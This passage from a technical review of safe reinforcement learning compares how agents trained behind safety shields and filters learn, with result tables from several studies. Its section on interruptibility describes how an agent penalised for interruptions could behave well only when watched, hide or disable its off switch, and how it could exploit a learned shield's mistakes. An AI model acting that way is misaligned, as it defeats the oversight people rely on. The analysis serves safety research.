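- Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan. If it cannot find one, the program draws another starting state.

The experiments trained PPO on proposed actions, with five random seeds per version. In the simulated task, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The reward at each time step was 1 for perfect tracking and fell with the drone's distance from the path, for a maximum return of 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them.

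They first tested every combination of the three changes, with a penalty weight of 1. The penalty increased the return and reduced violations during training, and the version with all three changes had the highest return. Each training step took about five times as long with all three, mostly because of the filter's planning. But agents trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than agents with standard training.

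The penalty also reduced chattering, in which the agent repeatedly steers toward a constraint and the filter repeatedly corrects its actions, so the drone's inputs oscillate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how quickly the inputs change.

They then varied the weight, using all three changes. The comparison agents trained without the filter and paid a constant β for each constraint violation. Every agent had the filter during evaluation, except in the column for return without it:

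| Training | Return | Return without filter | Input change | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
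| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The penalty weight had little effect on the return with the filter on. The returns for the three smaller weights were within 4 points of each other, with standard deviations around 14. A larger weight mainly made the flight smoother and the agent less dependent on the filter. With weights of 0.1 and 1, the agent was almost useless without the filter. With a weight of 10, it did as well on average without the filter as with it, although the results varied much more.

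Every version violated the constraints when the filter was off, including those that earned a high return. Larger weights led to fewer violations. With the filter on, no version violated the constraints during evaluation. The few violations in training came from deliberately softening the constraints so that the filter could always find a plan.

For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the agents in a more detailed simulation and then flew each version five times. The drone had to complete two figures of eight in 15 seconds, and the maximum possible return was 375. The violations in the table occurred during training in simulation.

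| Training | Return | Input change | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

Compared with the unpenalised agent, a weight of 1 increased the return by 20%, and a weight of 10 reduced the input change by 35%. The results were less favourable against β = 1. The paper reports a return up to 1.5% higher and an input change 7% higher, but the first figure comes from a weight of 1, which also made the inputs change 39% faster, and the second from a weight of 10, which also slightly lowered the return. The clearest advantage of training with the filter was the lower rate of violations, which would matter most to a designer training on a real drone.

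### How large the penalty should be

Markgraf and colleagues also tested several weights for the squared penalty. The table shows the mean returns for TD3 with the shield in the environment, and the average number of overrides per episode in brackets.

| Weight | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.5 (0.01) | −49.4 (194) | −34.2 (84) | −16.1 (17) |
| 0.1 | −13.2 (0.03) | −49.8 (170) | −34.2 (86) | −18.7 (3) |
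| 0.5 | −29.3 (0) | −43.8 (64) | −32.7 (80) | −20.0 (0.4) |
| 1 | −23.3 (0.07) | −43.3 (66) | −39.1 (94) | −23.1 (0) |
| 2 | −45.5 (0) | −42.8 (46) | −48.1 (97) | −20.9 (0) |

No penalty weight was best for all four tasks. Larger weights helped on the quadrotor. On the energy task, even the smallest weight reduced return somewhat, but it also removed most overrides.

The pendulum result is the most surprising. The unpenalised agent finished training with almost no overrides, so a penalty would barely have reduced its final policy's return. Yet training with a penalty weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. The penalty must therefore have affected what the agent learned during training. As in the detour example, the agent may have learned to avoid useful states while its proposals there were still unreliable.

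In the navigation task, the largest penalty weights increased the number of overrides. The effect was stronger with A2C, where overrides rose from 57 per episode without a penalty to 100 with a weight of 1, and the return fell from −19.5 to −50.2. The squared penalty grows with the size of each correction, so an agent can reduce it and still need a small correction at every step. This may explain part of the increase, but Markgraf and colleagues do not report the size of the corrections.

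The same weight can also have different effects in different tasks. For example, measuring an action in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the squared correction by 10,000. A designer can make weights easier to compare across tasks by scaling each action component to the same range and checking the typical penalty against the typical reward.

The detour example suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent stops making unsafe proposals. A penalty of 0.2 would keep the ledge attractive even to a learner that proposes "fast" half the time, and the designer could raise it to 1 once that share fell below 10%. Both Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues and Markgraf and colleagues kept the weight fixed throughout training, so neither group tested such a schedule. Changing the penalty makes stored rewards out of date, so an off-policy learner should store the original reward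 and subtract the current penalty at each update.

Iavorskaia and colleagues limit the penalty differently, applying it only to the first few takeovers in each episode. This keeps the total penalty from outweighing the reward for success, which the arm rarely receives early in training. The disadvantage is that later takeovers in the same episode carry no penalty.

Zhang and colleagues use no penalty. They argue that a safety term in the task policy's objective can conflict with the task. A small weight permits violations, and a large one makes the policy too cautious. Like Hunt and colleagues, they prove that the best policy trained through a perfect filter matches the best safe policy, so the objective does not need a penalty. In a walking task, their humanoid robot was safe in 99.95% of trials and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter.

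This shows that an agent can do well without an override penalty, but not that adding one would have made it worse. The penalties in the comparisons were for harm and applied to agents without a filter. The proof concerns the best possible policy, so it does not rule out that an override penalty could help training reach that policy.

### What the penalty costs in interruptibility

Safe interruptibility requires that overrides leave the learned policy unchanged, but a penalty gives the agent an incentive to avoid them. The agent can do this by changing its proposals or by avoiding the states where overrides happen, and Langlois and Everitt warn about both.

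The penalty can make a learner account for overrides it would otherwise ignore. In the original ledge task, with a shield that catches "fast" 99% of the time, Q-learning on executed actions values "fast" at 10, so the agent takes the ledge. Suppose that after each override the program adds a second tuple that gives "fast" a return of 4 − 1 = 3. The value of "fast" then settles near 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 10 = 3.07, and the agent takes the detour. If the designer later switches off the shield, the agent still takes the detour and earns 6 instead of 9.

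With a permanent automatic shield, this is usually what the designer wants. The agent earns 6, compared with 3.654 for the indifferent learner. If it reaches B, it proposes "slow", unlike the unpenalised learners, so it doesn't cause damage on the 1% of occasions when the shield fails.

The penalty is also hard to exploit if the shield checks every step by a fixed rule and the agent cannot tamper with it. The agent can then avoid overrides only by proposing actions the rule permits or by staying out of states where it often proposes forbidden ones. Staying out of those states can reduce reward, as in the detour example, but it does not weaken the shield. The penalty may be easier to exploit if the shield learns or relies on sensors the agent can influence, because the agent could avoid the penalty by finding unsafe actions that the shield mistakenly permits.

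Human interruptions lack most of these safeguards. A person may interrupt for reasons unrelated to the agent's choice of action, and then no proposal would have avoided the penalty. In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, rain interrupts half of the robot's trips outside. A robot that ignored the interruptions would value a trip at 1 and sorting indoors at 0.6. If each interruption subtracted 1 from the reward for going outside, a trip would be worth 0.5 and the robot would stay indoors. The penalty would recreate the bias that safe interruptibility is meant to prevent.

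People also do not watch every step, so a penalty for human interruptions depends on whether someone saw the problem and acted. An agent that can tell when it is being watched can avoid the penalty by behaving well only at those times, by hiding, or by disabling the off switch. A person who interrupts less often because the agent looks well behaved would have less chance to notice such behavior.

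Iavorskaia and colleagues show why designers may still want to penalise human takeovers. Their robot arm starts from a policy trained on 20 human demonstrations and learns corrections to it, on tasks such as inserting a peg and routing a cable. The penalty is largest just before a takeover and shrinks with each earlier step, because earlier steps are less likely to have caused the problem. If it starts at 1 and halves with each step back, the last three steps lose 1, 0.5 and 0.25 of reward, counting back from the takeover. Tests that removed parts of the method showed that this penalty made training substantially more efficient, although learning directly from the person's corrections mattered more.

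The conditions in that experiment limit the risk. The operators watched the arm throughout training and took over only when it was likely to fail, cause damage or leave the task beyond recovery, so avoiding a takeover mostly meant avoiding a failure. If an operator had also stopped the arm because someone walked into the room, the penalty would have discouraged whatever the arm was doing at the time.

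A system with both an automatic shield and a human stop button can record which of them caused each override and penalise the agent only for the shield's overrides. This removes the extra incentive to avoid human interruptions, but it does not make the agent indifferent to them. An agent that trains on proposed actions still loses reward when a person interrupts it, and it learns from that loss even without a penalty.

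## Testing the learning tuples with the shield on and off

A designer who is unsure which tuple suits a task can train agents with each one and compare them. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the shield and its replacement rule, the algorithm's settings, the starting states and the random seeds. Agents that share a seed begin with the same network and take the same first steps, but their data diverge soon after the first override. Matching seeds removes only some of the noise, so each tuple still needs several runs.

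Tuning can also bias the result. If the designer tunes the step size for the penalty tuple and reuses it for the other tuples, the penalty tuple has an advantage. Markgraf and colleagues avoided this by tuning on the unshielded task.

The usual "both" option adds both a second update and a penalty, so comparing it with the proposed-action tuple does not show which one caused a difference. Adding a version that records both tuples without a penalty would help separate the two effects.

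### What to measure

After training, the designer freezes each policy and runs it with the shield on, then again in simulation with the shield off.

| Measurement | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Return, shield on | unsafe proposals that the shield replaces at no cost |
| Override rate | unsafe proposals in states the agent rarely visits, and the size of each correction |
| Share of proposals that are unsafe | how much harm each one would do |
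| Return, shield off | damage that the reward leaves out |
| Violations, shield off | an agent that stays safe by doing nothing useful |

The ledge task shows why no single measurement is enough. Suppose each test episode starts at B, where the shield replaces "fast" with "slow". Going fast with the shield off counts as a violation.

| Training tuple | Proposal at B | Return, shield on | Overrides | Return, shield off | Violations, shield off |
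|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, tie broken towards "fast" | fast | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Penalty or both | slow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Executed action, values start at 0 | slow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Executed action, values start at 10 | fast | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

All four agents earn the same with the shield on. With it off, the agents that go fast earn more, because the reward doesn't account for the risk of damage. The third agent looks as well trained as the second, but it proposes "slow" only because its value for "fast" stayed at its starting value of zero. Repeating the test with other starting values would reveal this.

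The override rate also depends on the starting state. If episodes began at A, the first agent would take the detour and never reach B, so its override rate would be zero. The test should therefore include starting states that the trained agent would normally avoid.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the return does not reveal safety violations. In a task where the agent can slip into lava, a PPO agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

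The override rate can exceed the share of unsafe proposals, because a cautious shield also rejects safe actions. To check whether a proposal was unsafe, the designer can run it in a simulator from a copy of the state and then let a backup controller try to prevent an accident. With a mask, the override rate is always zero, so the designer has to check what the policy would choose without the mask. The designer should test every agent on the same states. Otherwise an agent that rarely enters dangerous states will make few unsafe proposals even if it hasn't learned which actions are unsafe there.

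Once the shield is off, even a low rate of unsafe proposals can affect most episodes. If 1% of proposals are unsafe and each episode lasts 200 steps, about 87% of episodes will contain at least one unsafe proposal, assuming the steps are independent.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared all four tuples on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent applies a torque to balance a pendulum upright. In the second, it holds a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The shield uses a set of states in which a suitable controller can always keep the system, as long as disturbances stay within known bounds. It accepts an action only if every possible next state is in that set.

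The experiments used five algorithm settings: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, TD3, soft actor-critic and a deep Q-network (DQN). Each combination had ten seeds and trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the quadrotor. The penalty was a constant.

The study's main conclusions come from the quadrotor's training curves, averaged over the five settings. The penalty tuple had the highest reward and the fewest overrides with both replacement and projection. Executed-action tuples appeared to improve results with projection and worsen them with replacement.

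The results for each algorithm are less uniform. The tables below give the mean reward of the trained quadrotor agents over 30 episodes with the shield on, and the override rate in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the last row averages the five settings.

With random replacement:

| Algorithm | Proposed action | Penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
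| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |
| Soft actor-critic | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| Average | −0.18 (8%) | −0.16 (6%) | −0.25 (36%) | −0.24 (17%) |

With projection:

| Algorithm | Proposed action | Penalty | Executed action | Both |
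|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| DQN | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| Soft actor-critic | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |
| Average | −0.24 (37%) | −0.21 (24%) | −0.27 (44%) | −0.24 (30%) |

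Nearly all the harm from executed-action tuples occurred under PPO, where the shield ended up overriding 68 to 86% of the agent's actions. With continuous PPO, the standard deviation of the reward rounds to zero for both kinds of shield, so bad luck in a few episodes cannot explain the failure. The policy-gradient theory predicts this result. Under PPO, the reward for the "both" option fell between those for the penalty and executed-action tuples in all four comparisons.

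The final rewards do not support the general claim that executed-action tuples help projection. Averaged over all five settings, executed-action tuples did slightly worse than proposed-action tuples, at −0.27 against −0.24. Without the two PPO settings, they did slightly better, at −0.15 against −0.18. Any benefit is therefore small and limited to the off-policy algorithms. The training curves may differ from the tables because they show rewards during learning, while the tables show the finished agents' rewards.

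The benefit for TD3 and soft actor-critic is a little surprising. Krasowski and colleagues describe no matching change to the actor's update, so these agents seem to have used the bypass design, in which the critic has no data on forbidden proposals. That design did no visible harm here, perhaps because the critics happened to extrapolate helpfully.

Soft actor-critic earned almost the same reward with every tuple. With replacement, the shield overrode its action in only about 5% of steps, so the tuples rarely differed. With projection, the shield overrode its action in about half of steps. The proposed and executed actions would still have been nearly identical if projection moved each action only slightly, but the paper does not report the size of the corrections.

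#### Does a larger correction explain the harm?

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that executed-action tuples hurt replacement more than projection because replacement changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the substituted action itself. They add that the effect is most prominent under PPO because PPO is on-policy.

The second part of this explanation fits the results better than the first. On the pendulum, executed-action tuples did far more damage with projection:

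| Algorithm | Projection, proposed | Projection, executed | Replacement, proposed | Replacement, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.06 (0%) | −1.14 (76%) | −0.07 (0%) | −0.13 (1%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.15 (3%) | −0.52 (28%) | −0.09 (0%) | −0.09 (0%) |

All other shielded pendulum agents that used replacement or projection scored between −0.06 and −0.14. If the size of the correction were the main problem, projection should have been the safer choice here too.

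A different mechanism could explain the pendulum result. The pendulum task's rewards are never positive, so until PPO's baseline has adjusted, every executed action looks bad and the update moves the policy away from it. When the policy mostly proposes torques above the limit, projection executes the limit itself, so the update moves the policy further into the forbidden range. Random replacement can cause the same drift, but it also tries many permitted torques, and once the baseline is accurate, the updates move the policy back toward the better ones. Projection keeps executing the limit, whose advantage is by then close to zero.

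On the pendulum, the DQN agents trained on executed actions scored −0.07 with almost no overrides, even though the ledge task suggests that they would keep proposing blocked torques. The true values are negative, so a network whose estimates start near zero would at first rate an untested torque above every torque it has learned about. The agents probably learned to avoid blocked torques because the shield blocks each torque only in some states. They can execute the same torque elsewhere, and the network generalises from those results.

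#### How much the penalty helped

The penalty's average advantage on the quadrotor also comes largely from PPO. With replacement, the penalty raised continuous PPO's reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and changed the other four results by at most 0.02. With projection, the largest gain was for discrete PPO, from −0.34 to −0.24, while continuous PPO did slightly worse. Several PPO results have standard deviations of 0.1 or more, so the ranking of the tuples is less certain than the failure of executed-action PPO.

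The penalty's effect on overrides is clearer in some settings. With projection, it reduced them from 46% to 2% for discrete PPO and from 12% to zero for DQN. Krasowski and colleagues also tried a failsafe controller as the replacement, and the penalty then reduced overrides from 27% to 8% for continuous PPO, from 41% to 1% for discrete PPO and from 17% to 4% for soft actor-critic. Despite having fewer overrides, continuous PPO earned a slightly lower reward with the penalty, at −0.31 against −0.27 without it.

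Both tasks favour penalties because the agent has to hold a system at a target inside the safe set, so an agent that learns to avoid overrides is usually also learning the task. The benchmark includes nothing like a race or a crowded warehouse, where the best action may lie at the limit of what the shield permits. The paper warns that other environments may need a carefully tuned penalty, or that penalties could fail altogether.

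The paper also argues that results on small systems should carry over, because engineers often describe a real machine with a simplified model plus disturbances. This is a good reason to expect the shield to carry over, but a weaker reason to expect the ranking of the tuples to, since the learner still has to deal with the whole task.

### Rankings and penalties in the grid worlds

An earlier experiment seems to favour leaving the penalty out. Besides the 15×9 grid world with the moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues trained Q-learners in a 9×9 grid world with four bombs. The robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps.

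The 9×9 grid experiment compared three agents. The first had no shield. The second also had no shield but received large penalties for unsafe actions. The third had a shield, ranked three actions at each step and received a penalty for corrected actions. The first and third agents reached the maximum reward, and the third learned faster. The second never reached it. In this grid, then, an agent could be penalized and still reach the maximum reward, at least when it had a shield.

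In the 15×9 grid, all four shielded agents updated the rejected and the executed actions after an override. They differed in how many actions they ranked and whether they paid a penalty:

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One action proposed | suboptimal path | suboptimal path |
| Three actions ranked | optimal path | suboptimal path |

The agent that proposed one action and received no penalty also missed the optimal path, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. The paper does not report the number of repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the pattern was due to chance.

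In theory, the penalty should not have changed the best path, because the robot could always propose a permitted move itself. This reasoning does not apply to a learner that cannot observe everything the shield reacts to, which here includes the opponent's position.

Suppose the learner's table stored one value for each move in each cell, regardless of the opponent's position. A move along the short route leads to a return of 5 when the opponent is away. A third of the time the opponent is close, and the shield substitutes a move that leads to a return of 4. The short route is worth 4.67 on average, so the agent prefers it to a longer route worth 4.2. A penalty of 2 per override lowers the short route's value to 4, so the agent takes the longer one. If the table did include the opponent's position, slow exploration or chance would be a more likely explanation.

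The two papers also tested the penalty for different purposes. A Q-table that records both tuples needs the penalty only to break ties. The agents in the pendulum and quadrotor benchmark used neural networks, and most had continuous actions, so the penalty could help them more. The quadrotor could also avoid overrides by flying well, whereas the robot in the grid might have had to give up a short route near the opponent to avoid them. The results are compatible if the penalty helps when avoiding overrides is part of doing the task well, and hurts when the best route runs through states where overrides are common.

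### Removing the shield in Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* ran its shielded Snake players with the shield off, which neither benchmark did with its shielded agents. A player wins by collecting all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield blocks corridors whose collision risk is above a threshold.

The agents trained for 270,000 steps under one of four conditions:

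- no shield
- a shield with a threshold of 0.01, which blocks almost any risk
- an informed shield with the same threshold and a reward of −100 for each blocked action
- an informed shield with a threshold of 0.5

The experiment used two versions of the reward. The conservative agent earned most of its reward from apples. The reckless agent earned 10 for an apple but 100 for a win by any means, which encouraged it to get close to its opponent. During training, every shielded agent outperformed the unshielded one.

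Every 10,000 steps, the experimenters paused training and ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield. They then reversed the order. For both reward versions, the agent trained without a shield earned more and had fewer collisions. The table gives the final results for the reckless agent, also over 1,000 games. The shield in these tests had a threshold of 0.01.

| Training | Reward, shield on | Reward, shield off | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off |
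|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 95.97 | 78.13 | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, 0.01 | 93.26 | 39.06 | 906 | 698 |
| Informed shield, 0.01 | 97.50 | 60.28 | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, 0.5 | 96.89 | 45.05 | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, the differences in the number of wins are small enough to be due to chance. A designer who tested only with the shield on would conclude that the training method hardly mattered. With the shield off, the uninformed agent lost 54 points of reward, compared with 18 for the agent trained without a shield.

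The uninformed agent had no tuples for blocked actions, so it could not learn to avoid them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* points out that without negative rewards, an unsafe action can look like a safe alternative.

The informed shield with a threshold of 0.01 supplied some of the missing information and closed about half of the reward gap between the uninformed agent and the unshielded one. It won 78 more games than the uninformed agent, a difference too large to attribute to luck in the games. However, the table covers only one trained policy per condition, so another training run could give a different gap.

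The paper suggests that the informed agents still did worse because the penalty comes too early. The shield penalises actions that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent loses the game when it crashes. The agent may find it harder to connect the early penalty with the danger.

The penalty is also the same for every blocked action. At a threshold of 0.01, an action with a 2% risk of a collision and one that makes a collision certain both receive a penalty of 100. An agent without a shield needs to have learned which is worse, especially if it has already made a mistake and every option is risky. The shield also kept the agents out of many dangerous positions during training, so they had little practice at escaping. A different tuple could not have provided that practice.

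The agent trained without a shield did get that practice, but it had actual collisions during training. Those collisions are harmless in a game or a simulator, but allowing them on a physical robot would defeat the purpose of the shield.

A penalty can sometimes prepare an agent for the shield's removal much better than it did in Snake. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, a large enough penalty preserved the agent's return when the filter was removed, but not its safety.

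### Keeping or removing the filter in recent work

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes three ways to use a safety filter. The first is to add it only at deployment. The second is to filter actions during training and train the policy on the executed actions, though the policy may then come to rely on the filter. The third is to add information about the filter to training, such as the size of its corrections, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions directly.

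Some recent methods let the policy depend on the filter and keep the filter on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trains a task policy in an environment where every action is filtered, then deploys it with the same filter. The paper proves that this can produce the best safe policy, as Hunt and colleagues did for their wrapper. The guarantee covers the policy and filter together, so it gives no reason to expect the policy to be safe without the filter.

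*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, for robots that play competitive games. The filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. The task policy trains with these corrections applied and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

An agent can learn to avoid unsafe choices from proposed-action tuples only when an override puts it at a disadvantage, such as by losing it time or position in the game. A policy can therefore have few overrides in a game where they are a disadvantage and still make unsafe choices in states where they are not. Tests with the shield on would not show whether those choices are dangerous.

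*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for humanoid robots with a filter, then deploys the policy without it, because the robots' limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own state make a filter difficult to run on them. During training in simulation, the filter corrects the proposed motion and PPO receives an additional safety reward.

The filter is based on a control barrier function, h(q), which is positive when the robot's position q is safe and zero at the boundary. A commanded velocity v must satisfy

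∇h(q) · v ≥ −α h(q)

which limits how fast the robot can approach the boundary. If h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α is 2 per second, the robot can approach at up to 2 metres a second from 1 metre away, but at only 0.5 from 25 centimetres. A formula gives the nearest permitted velocity, so the program does not need to run an optimisation at each training step.

The condition describes continuous motion, whereas a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the value of h after k filtered steps is at least

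(1 − αΔt)^k h(q₀) − μ(Δt) / (αΔt)

where μ(Δt) bounds the error from moving in steps. The last term approaches zero as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of up to 0.01 seconds short enough in practice.

The safety reward depends on the robot's position and the velocity the policy proposed, so it serves the same purpose as a penalty tuple. Yang and colleagues explain that the policy may never learn the constraint from the filter alone, while a safety reward alone would not prevent unsafe actions during training. With both, the reward encourages the policy to change its proposals while the filter handles unsafe ones.

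They report that a Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter, under commands that would make an ordinary policy fail. They also varied the simulated dynamics during training, which probably helped the policy cope with the real robot. The result shows that a filter can be removed when training has prepared the policy for it. It does not show which tuple is best, because the method needs a safety reward tied to the proposed action. The proof covers only filtered motion, so the evidence for safety without the filter comes from tests of the robot.
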